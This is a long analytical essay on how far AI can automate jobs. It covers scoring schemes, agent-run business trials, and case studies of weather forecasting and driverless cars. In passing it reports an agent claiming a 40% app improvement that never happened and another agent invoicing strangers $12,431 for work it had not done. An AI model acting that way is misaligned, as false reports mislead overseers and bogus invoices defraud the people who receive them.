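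The evidence for the first premise was narrow when Douglas and Bricken made the argument. Douglas said reinforcement learning had conclusively reached expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics. He acknowledged there was no evidence of models learning from as few examples as people do. Later that year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Poor generalisation makes the other two premises harder to satisfy, but it doesn't refute the first, because more data can make up for it.

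Mechanize's slogan can mean two things. The first is that developers can collect data on every case a job involves, so that nothing in the job is out of distribution. Read this way, the slogan is true but uninformative. The second, more interesting claim is that practising a wide enough variety of tasks will produce skill at tasks nobody included. Small-scale experiments by Li and Webb and by Raventós and colleagues support this claim, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with it. Xi and colleagues found that practice in a single environment helped little in others, but they used small models and a handful of environments, so their result may not hold for training on hundreds of rich ones.

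The second premise depends on whether anybody can score the work. Douglas expected models to help win a Nobel Prize before they wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more steps in scientific work can be checked. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is hard to score how well a program follows a customer's vague wishes, or whether its code will be easy to maintain. Mechanize's *Software Engineer*, an undated job advertisement, states that models still fail at the parts of software engineering that need the most judgement. Some feedback also takes a fixed time to arrive. Douglas gave the example of biology, where progress must wait for cells to grow.

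The third premise holds for common tasks and fails for rare ones. Suppose it costs $2 million to record demonstrations and build an environment for one task. If the task occupies 1,000 people who each earn $60,000 a year, their wages come to $60 million a year and the investment pays for itself in about 12 days. If the task occupies only 20 people, the investment takes 20 months to pay for itself, and if that task changes every year, it never does. Many jobs consist largely of such small and changing tasks, so no one may collect the data for them even if present methods could learn every one. General skill that carried over to new tasks would remove this obstacle, so the dispute about transfer matters more than the size of the wage bill.

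Even Mechanize's founders did not expect full automation to be quick. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Ege Erdil why it should take another 30 years to automate everything people do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu thought it would take somewhat less time. Erdil and colleagues suggest that software engineering may be one of the first office jobs to be partly automated and one of the last to be fully automated.

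### Learning during the work

Patel disagreed with Douglas and Bricken. A few days later, he wrote up his objection in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), where he describes the lack of continual learning as a huge bottleneck.

1. Most jobs depend on things that a worker learns while doing them, such as an employer's preferences.
2. No training set collected beforehand can contain these things.
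3. A model whose parameters stay fixed can't learn them during the work.
4. Therefore such a model can't do most jobs, however much data went into its training.

He gives the example of editing transcripts. A model can rewrite one, but he can't teach it his taste over several months, so he still hires a person. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of office employment would disappear.

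In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds an argument from how the laboratories were spending their money. He reasons that they wouldn't train models to make a consultant's slides if they expected the models to learn such skills on the job. The spending is some evidence that the laboratories didn't expect this, but it has another explanation. If a million customers want slides, training the skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately.

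The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third, which is now false as a general statement. The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* usefully distinguishes being able to perform any intellectual task from being able to learn any. A system doesn't need to know Karakalpak, a Central Asian language, if it can learn it when somebody asks. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Douglas described a model that could translate a rare language it had known nothing about after reading material on it in the prompt. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are stronger evidence, because the systems had to discover the rules through their own actions while their parameters stayed fixed.

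A weaker claim remains plausible, namely that fixed parameters are not enough for learning that builds up over months. If the messages and documents in a job come to 50,000 words a day, they add up to 11 million words over 220 working days. A model that relies on notes has to leave most of this out and choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. GPT-6 Astra scored lower when it could carry forward only its own notes, which shows that such losses can lower performance even within one game.

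The alternative is to keep changing the parameters, and companies have begun to sell this. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connects an open model to a customer's software, collects data on how well the model works, and retrains it automatically. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to train systems for contract analysis and company valuation. Developers can therefore choose whether a model's training set stays fixed.

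One difficulty with retraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages older skills. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a proposal by Google researchers for a model that alternates between working and "sleeping". While working, the model keeps new information in short-term memory. During the sleep phase, it moves that information into small added modules, so the existing parameters don't have to change, and then practises on examples it generated itself.

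Researchers at Georgia Tech tested a related method, Synapse, on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have seen. According to Inc. Russia, one model writes news articles, questions and sample answers about the events, and another trains on them. After this training, Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% using a strong alternative method. It gained most on questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up in a database worked better. The researchers haven't tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

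Another difficulty is that feedback at work is ambiguous. Douglas described closing a coding model's suggestion that was 90% right and copying the part he wanted. A system that treated the closed suggestion as a failure would learn that a mostly correct answer was wrong. An engineer can reduce this problem by asking workers to mark what was wrong, but the workers then spend part of the time the system saves on teaching it.

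Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think continual learning is needed in principle. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any system or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating. They also think catastrophic forgetting can be fixed. They have founded a company to build systems that learn continually, so like Mechanize they have a commercial interest in their view. If they are right, no fixed system could do every job indefinitely, but it doesn't follow that every job needs frequent updates. A system that reads invoices may need one a year.

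### Tasks that need a person

For some tasks, it matters who does them. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, but people still pay to watch human champions. A visit from a friend after a death, a personal apology and a live concert lose much of their value if a machine replaces the person. A machine might produce the same words or sounds, but in this sense it could not do the task, because the recipient wanted them from a person. Better generalisation would not change that, although recipients may change their minds or turn out to care less than they thought. Someone who insists on a human pianist at a concert may be happy with generated music in a shop.

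Other tasks require somebody who can be held responsible. A judge who signs a ruling or an engineer who certifies a bridge can lose their position or face a lawsuit. A program can't be punished in these ways, so accuracy alone doesn't qualify it for the role. But responsibility can often be separated from the rest of the work. A program may do all the calculations for the bridge while the engineer checks and signs them, and the law may eventually allow the program's manufacturer to be liable instead.

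This separation has a limit, because a signature means little if the person signing has no time to check the report. Someone who approves 400 reports in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She is still formally responsible for them, but she can't have judged whether most of them were right. An employer assessing such a job has to decide how much checking the responsibility requires, and count that time as human work even if the program is more accurate than she is.

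## Scoring tasks for automation and checking the scores against results

An employer with hundreds of tasks must decide which to examine first, and arguments about what is possible in principle rarely help with that. Since 2003, researchers have built several schemes that score tasks or whole occupations by how easily machines could do them. Most use O\*NET, an American government database of about 900 occupations and their tasks. Some are now old enough to compare with what machines went on to do.

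### Routine tasks and the left turn

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. An early draft, quoted in Brandes and Wattenhofer's *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), defined a task as routine if "it can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". Bookkeeping and sorting parts are routine, while legal writing and truck driving are not. This division matched what computers could do at the time well. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that American work had shifted from routine tasks towards non-routine thinking, especially in industries that had adopted computers quickly.

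In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to respond to so many things at once. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on board who could take over.

Levy and Murnane were largely right that nobody could write down all the rules of driving, but engineers could still train networks on examples despite Polanyi's paradox. Getting from those first miles to a driverless service took much longer, as described in the next section.

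### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 of 702 jobs as automatable or not, choosing the jobs they were most sure about. They then took nine O\*NET ratings that they thought reflected what was hard to automate. Three concerned dexterity and cramped workplaces, two concerned originality and the arts, and four concerned social skills such as negotiation and caring for others. A statistical model estimated the probability that each job was automatable from how closely its ratings resembled those of the labelled jobs.

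Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They meant that machines might become able to do these jobs, perhaps within a decade or two, and did not predict how many people would lose their work. The probabilities are less precise than they look, because they depend on 70 labels that Frey and Osborne described as subjective. Brandes and Wattenhofer point out that computer programmers had a 48% probability of automation and developers of software applications 4%, although the two jobs share many tasks.

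### The machine-learning suitability rubric

Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell looked at tasks instead. In a 2017 article in *Science*, they listed conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including plenty of examples, clear feedback and some tolerance of errors. With Daniel Rock, they then published scores based on a rubric of 23 statements. Paid online workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement fitted each of 2,069 work activities.

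The table paraphrases eight of the statements and gives illustrative scores for coding invoices (assigning each supplier's bill to the right account) and negotiating an office lease.

| Subject | Statement | Coding invoices | Negotiating a lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs and outputs can be machine-readable | 5 | 3 |
| Data | A computer records the information, or could | 5 | 2 |
| Repetition | The task is routine and frequent | 5 | 2 |
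| Repetition | Each instance is done much like the others, and the actions can be measured | 4 | 2 |
| Measurable outcome | Feedback on success is immediate | 3 | 2 |
| Measurable outcome | Errors are tolerable | 4 | 2 |
| Other | The task needs no long-term planning | 5 | 1 |
| Other | The task needs no wide-ranging conversation | 5 | 1 |
| | **Average** | **4.5** | **1.9** |

A company with 50,000 coded invoices has that many labelled examples, and an accountant will correct most new mistakes by the end of the month. But the same company may negotiate only one lease every five years, partly in unrecorded telephone calls. Even a signed lease is poor feedback, because the company never learns the lowest rent the landlord would have accepted.

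The rubric gives all 23 statements equal weight, which can hide a fatal problem. A task that scores 5 on 22 statements and 1 on the availability of data averages 4.8, although there may be no data to train on. An engineer should therefore read the answers about data, repetition and feedback separately.

Averages for whole occupations are even less informative. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, recalculated them for 923 occupations. The averages ranged only from 2.83 to 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and morticians ranked second. Most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, so their averages are close together and small differences in the ratings can change a job's rank a great deal.

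### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, asks whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted tasks into those where the model alone could do this, those where it would need extra software, and the rest. With E₁ and E₂ as the shares of a job's tasks in the first two groups, the job's main exposure score is

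$$\beta = E_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_2$$

If three of a job's ten tasks are in the first group and four in the second, its exposure is 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in jobs where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed.

Exposure is different from automation, because a task can count as fully exposed even if a person still does half the work. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate how much of each task a model could do by itself. Across occupations, this automation score averaged 0.32 and never exceeded 0.84.

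### Whether frequent tasks score higher

Brandes and Wattenhofer tested whether the tasks that take up most of a job are the easiest to automate, as one might expect if they produce the most data. They found almost no correlation between a task's share of its job and its probability of automation. To get the task probabilities, they divided Frey and Osborne's job probabilities among the tasks in each job, estimating each task's share of the working time from how often people performed it. They chose task probabilities that averaged to the job's probability and were as similar as possible for related tasks.

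They concluded that frequent tasks are no more likely to be automated, but this goes further than their evidence. The task probabilities came from Frey and Osborne's job scores, so nobody had observed whether machines could do the tasks. The probabilities were also erratic. For judges, "write decisions on cases" got 100%, while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them got zero. A task's share of a job is also a poor measure of the available data, since a task that fills 2% of a million people's time produces far more examples than one that fills half the time of 100 people. Repetition within a job doesn't predict these ratings, but it may still help a network learn.

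### Comparing the scores with each other and with employment

Steele and Cruz compared seven measures, including one they built from records of how people used Claude and ChatGPT in 2025. Frey and Osborne's scores, the suitability rubric and a measure based on patents ranked jobs very differently from each other and from later measures. Frey and Osborne's scores fell as salaries rose, the rubric's scores were unrelated to salary, and scores on newer measures rose with salary. An adviser using Frey and Osborne's scores in 2013 would have sent people towards many of the well-paid office jobs that the language-model scores now rate as highly exposed.

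Measures based on use also have weaknesses. About 85% of the tasks had no recorded Claude queries, which may mean that Claude couldn't do them or that nobody had tried. Steele and Cruz had to assume how much of each task AI could take over, choosing 80% for the tasks with the most queries and 5% for those with none. They average several measures to depend less on any one set of assumptions. This helps career advisers hedge against errors in a single measure, but an average of measures of different things is hard to interpret.

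Steele and Cruz also review studies that compared scores with employment. Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) found that American firms with more exposed jobs advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs between 2010 and 2018. A measure based on human abilities predicted the growth in advertisements for AI jobs somewhat better than the suitability rubric did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment fell by up to 13% among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to automation by language models. But jobs that AI can do also tend to be jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a correlation of 0.7 between the two, and they think remote work better explains the decline in junior hiring. The newer scores identify where people use AI, but it is less certain that they predict who loses work.

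### What the scores leave out

None of the scores tells an employer what automation would cost. Suppose a person does a task for h dollars. A system's attempt costs a, checking it costs r, and it succeeds with probability p. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost is

$$a + r + (1-p)h$$

If a person would charge $100 to do the task (h), an attempt by the system costs $2, checking costs $30 and 80% of attempts succeed, the average cost falls to $52. If checking takes almost as long as doing the work and costs $85, the average cost rises to $107. The task and the system are the same in both cases, so no score for either would show this difference in cost.

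Reliability affects both p and the amount of checking. It matters more when tasks depend on each other, because small error rates add up over linked tasks, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Errors can also spread. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an agent that reported a 40% improvement in an app's performance when no development had taken place. Such inventions entered the agents' memories, and the agents later recalled them as facts.

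The tasks left to people can also limit the gain. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with a company whose output Y depends on technology A and human work H:

$$Y = \left(\frac{0.5}{A}+\frac{0.5}{H}\right)^{-1}$$

With ten units each of technology and human work, the company produces ten reports. Doubling the technology raises this to 13.3, and even unlimited technology could not raise it above 20 while the human work stays the same. If technology could easily replace the human work, output would have no such limit. An exposure score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

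The scores also reflect little about distribution shift. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell named stability as a condition in 2017, but the closest item in the rubric is whether instances of a task resemble each other. Invoice coding would get the same score at a company with the same suppliers every year and at one about to enter ten new countries.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests published in the autumn of 2025 measured finished work directly. For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task came with instructions and any necessary files, and required a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals compared the model's product with a human one without knowing which was which. In the first results, on a subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1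 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4. By November, OpenAI was apparently using an internal second version, which thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists among the benchmarks for GPT-6.2. Scores on the two versions can't be compared directly.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Reviewers compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Reviewers found poor quality in about 46% of the rejected work and missing parts in about 36%.

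Length explains some of the difference between the two tests. A GDPval task took a professional about seven hours on average, and a freelance project took about 29. If a project consisted of four independent pieces, each with a 47.6% chance of being good enough, all four would succeed only about 5% of the time. A model could therefore do fairly well on single pieces but complete very few whole projects. This comparison is rough, because tying with a human's work is not the same as having a client accept it. METR's time horizons, which the next section uses, measure the effect of length more directly.

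Scores also depend on the kind of work. Most GDPval products are documents, while many freelance projects required video, sound or 3D models, which the agents of the time handled badly. GDPval gives the model a well-defined task with the relevant files already collected, whereas in many jobs a large part of the work is finding out what somebody wants. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, a weakness that would mostly not show up in GDPval scores.

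The 2.5% was measured on agents from 2025 and doesn't indicate how well current ones perform. Scores on newer tests of multi-step office work fall between the two extremes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

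### Agents in charge of whole businesses

Putting an agent in charge of a business tests the links between tasks as well as the tasks themselves. Andon Labs, which builds such trials, began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in offices, for which agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay people to restock them. Fortune (2026) quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that after a year, he didn't think people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and in another office trial, Claude agents running a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and ran out of money (Futurism, *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*). In a simulated year of the same kind of business, the later model Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. The model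 and the setting both changed, so the comparison doesn't show how far success in the simulator carries over to a real business.

Running a café proved harder. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish used and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it failed to order bread in time. Andon Labs suspected that older orders had dropped out of the model's limited memory. The newspaper Kommersant put the loss at about $30,000 after two months. It also reported that customers, who were opponents in the sense used earlier, had talked the agent into cutting the price of an espresso from $3.50 to $1.

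The hardest trials require an agent to find customers for a new product. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand a small phone-app business. It made useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each, and they also earned nothing. One of them sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done.

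In December 2026, headlines reported that agents had run 15 businesses and lost money on all of them. The results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, which banned unsolicited messages to customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

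| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking doesn't measure business ability well. With five businesses per model, the gap of about $113 between Astra and Fable has a standard error of about $88 and could easily be due to chance. The benchmark also didn't include human competitors, and few people would make a profit within 77 hours of starting a company.

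All 12 sales came through Google advertisements, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its funeral-programme business took $338 from two customers and still lost $503. The reported losses exclude computing costs, so the true losses were larger. The agents could build a website, advertise and deliver a product, but they could not yet attract enough buyers to cover their costs. Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The claim that they are getting close is harder to support, because a loss over three days doesn't show how long it would take to make a profit.

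### Which criteria have predicted well

Answers to the rubric's questions about recorded data, repetition and measurable outcomes have matched the results best. Language models excelled early at programming and mathematics, which were among the first kinds of expert work they did well, and where examples are plentiful and software can check the result. The business trials fit this pattern. A vending machine sells similar products every week and records its takings immediately, while a new company has no past customers to learn from. This judgement rests on a few cases, because the employment studies track jobs rather than individual tasks.

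Criteria based on what seemed intellectually difficult have been poor predictors of automation. People who judged tasks by whether anybody could state the rules were wrong about driving. Tasks scored lower on the rubric if they involved abstract reasoning or wide-ranging conversation, and Frey and Osborne treated originality as a bottleneck to automation. Yet people now use language models heavily for writing, analysis and creative work.

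The results for social skills are mixed. Steele and Cruz found that people often used Claude for teaching and advising, though more often as a helper than as a replacement. People rarely used Claude or ChatGPT for negotiating, caring for others or coordinating a team. This is consistent with the lease's low score, but people may also prefer to have other people do these tasks.

Manual dexterity has been a better predictor so far, and most physical jobs still have low exposure in the newer measures. But dexterity may not remain a better predictor. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Because the robot was simulated, the score is better evidence that the obstacle is shrinking than that real robots can do the work.

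## Four tasks assessed from start to finish

An exposure score gives an employer a first guess about a task. To assess the task properly, the employer has to ask what will shift, whether the domain is stable, how much relevant data exists, how the system performed in tests, and which cases it should defer. The answers are quite different for weather forecasting, driving, predicting sepsis in hospitals and software engineering.

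### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. An AI weather model, such as Google's GraphCast, instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most such models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The years from 1979 to 2017, sampled every six hours, give about 57,000 global snapshots. Consecutive snapshots are much alike, so there are fewer independent examples than that, but few tasks have better records.

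The domain is also about as stable as a natural one can be, because the physics doesn't change. But as the climate warms, the atmosphere more often reaches states that were rare or absent in the training years. This is covariate shift, since a given state still develops in the same way. It is hard to say how unfamiliar a new state is, because a temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model's training data includes both cities.

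Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To find test cases, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for every calendar month and every grid cell on land outside Antarctica, then collected every case from 2018 and 2020 that went beyond those limits. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring cells in the same heatwave counted separately.

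Over all of 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. On the records, HRES did better than every AI model at almost all lead times, with the largest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records. They also forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to miss the same events, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that both are right.

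They suggest several remedies. Developers could add simulated extremes to the training data, since physical climate models can produce plausible heatwaves that have never happened. The AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Developers could also build physical laws into the network, which resembles the constraint that let Trede and colleagues predict chaotic motion. Another option is to borrow methods from extreme-value statistics. Until one of these works, the researchers want forecasting centres to run AI and physical models side by side. "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI," Zhang says in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

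Two studies from October 2026 dispute the diagnosis. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, point out that the AI models in the comparison were trained to minimise squared error. Such a model predicts the average of all the ways the weather might develop, while HRES, a single physical run, shows only one of them.

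Suppose, for example, that departures from the usual temperature have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and a physical run gives the true departure plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecast with the smallest squared error is then 0.8 times the run. Over all days, its root-mean-square error is 1.8 °C, compared with 2 °C for the run. On a day that is really 12 °C hotter than usual, the run is still right on average, with an error of 2 °C. The reduced forecast is 2.4 °C too cool on average, with an error of 2.9 °C, and on a day 16 °C hotter than usual it is 3.2 °C too cool. The reduced forecast is therefore more accurate than the run on ordinary days but less accurate on extreme ones, and the gap widens as the extreme grows, although both contain exactly the same information.

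Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this by repeating the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better, though there were far fewer of these cases. The reduced forecast in the example would do better than the original in that comparison, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of reference data may explain some of the rest. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) re-examined the forecasts for 2020, comparing every model first with ERA5 and then with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. For forecasts two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when ECMWF's estimate was the reference. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either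 reference.

Both new studies also tested AI systems that produce an ensemble, meaning several dozen forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them with ECMWF's physical ensemble of 50 runs, using heat in 2022. They scored the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{average of } (p - o)^2$$

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 improved this score by 24% and a second system, WeatherGen, by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physical ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked. For WeatherNext 2 the share was 9% to 17%. Statistical correction of the physical ensemble, which forecasting centres routinely apply, reduced its misses to a similar level but improved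 its Brier score by only 14%.

The size of the advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI system had trained on directly, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. About half of the station records were still hotter than all of its forecasts.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records at lead times from two to ten days, with ERA5 as the reference. The results for wind were mixed, and the smallest system did worse than the physical ensemble throughout. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases where no record fell, because it had raised fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but they don't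 show that the system predicts actual records better. Only 28 cases in the year exceeded the old heat record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation, which is too few to say much about records that extreme.

The evidence therefore no longer supports a general claim that AI forecasts fail beyond the historical record. For heat, the best AI ensembles now seem at least as good as the leading physical one. For wind the question is open, and neither of the new studies tested rain. Wessel and colleagues found that AI forecasts of record heat were no worse than the physical ones, but they say this doesn't rule out a limit on extrapolation.

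A forecasting centre can reasonably let AI produce its routine temperature forecasts. It should keep the physical model running, because most AI models still need a physical system to estimate the starting state of the atmosphere, and because the two kinds of model make different mistakes. When their forecasts of a dangerous event differ, a meteorologist should decide whether to issue the warning. This form of deferral needs unusually little extra computing, since the AI forecast takes minutes on a single graphics card.

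### Driving

Driving is mostly routine, and the rules of the road change slowly. The difficulty is that the most serious errors are extremely rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much test driving it would take to show that a driverless car is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of F per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the tester needs enough miles that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

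$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies during the test, the test must cover about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes even more driving. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about $1.96\sqrt{x}$, so the tester needs 96 deaths to reach that precision, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them on sale.

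Instead, companies put small fleets into service and collected the miles there. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest record. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. This happens to be almost exactly the distance in the calculation, but it doesn't complete the test. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the company still hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately. The 1.09 figure includes motorways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's safety comparison covers ordinary city streets. Waymo also changed its software many times, so the total combines the records of different versions.

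More common outcomes can be assessed sooner. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

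The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injuries in collisions at junctions but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions, which now make up about half of all their injury crashes. A driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so better driving software may not be able to prevent some of the remaining crashes.

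These are the company's own figures, though its method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied that method to the first 56.7 million miles. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Companies that run driverless cars have to report even the slightest contact, while people often don't report a dented bumper. The institute's researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

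IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, on that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than people did, though the sample was small. Each city is a site in the sense used earlier, and differences this large are a reason not to assume that the average will hold in a new city.

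Critics also object to the comparison group. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with human drivers, some of them distracted or in old cars, so part of the difference may come from automatic braking rather than the driving software. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are. The figures support the claim that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars in these cities prevents injuries, but they don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down odd failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

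The main limits are place and weather. Waymo's safety figures come from five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. None of them gets appreciable snow, so the record contains almost no information about icy streets. In the earlier terms, snow lies outside the support of the test data, and another hundred million miles in Phoenix would not change that. An operator can defer for a whole city by suspending the service in conditions it hasn't tested.

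The cars also defer single decisions. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, for instance at confusing roadworks, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a route while the car still does the driving. This works as long as few cars need help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer them, and many cars stopped and blocked junctions. The earlier calculation of what deferral gains assumed that cases arrive independently. When one event causes the whole fleet to need help at once, the operator needs enough staff for the peak, or a safe way for each car to wait.

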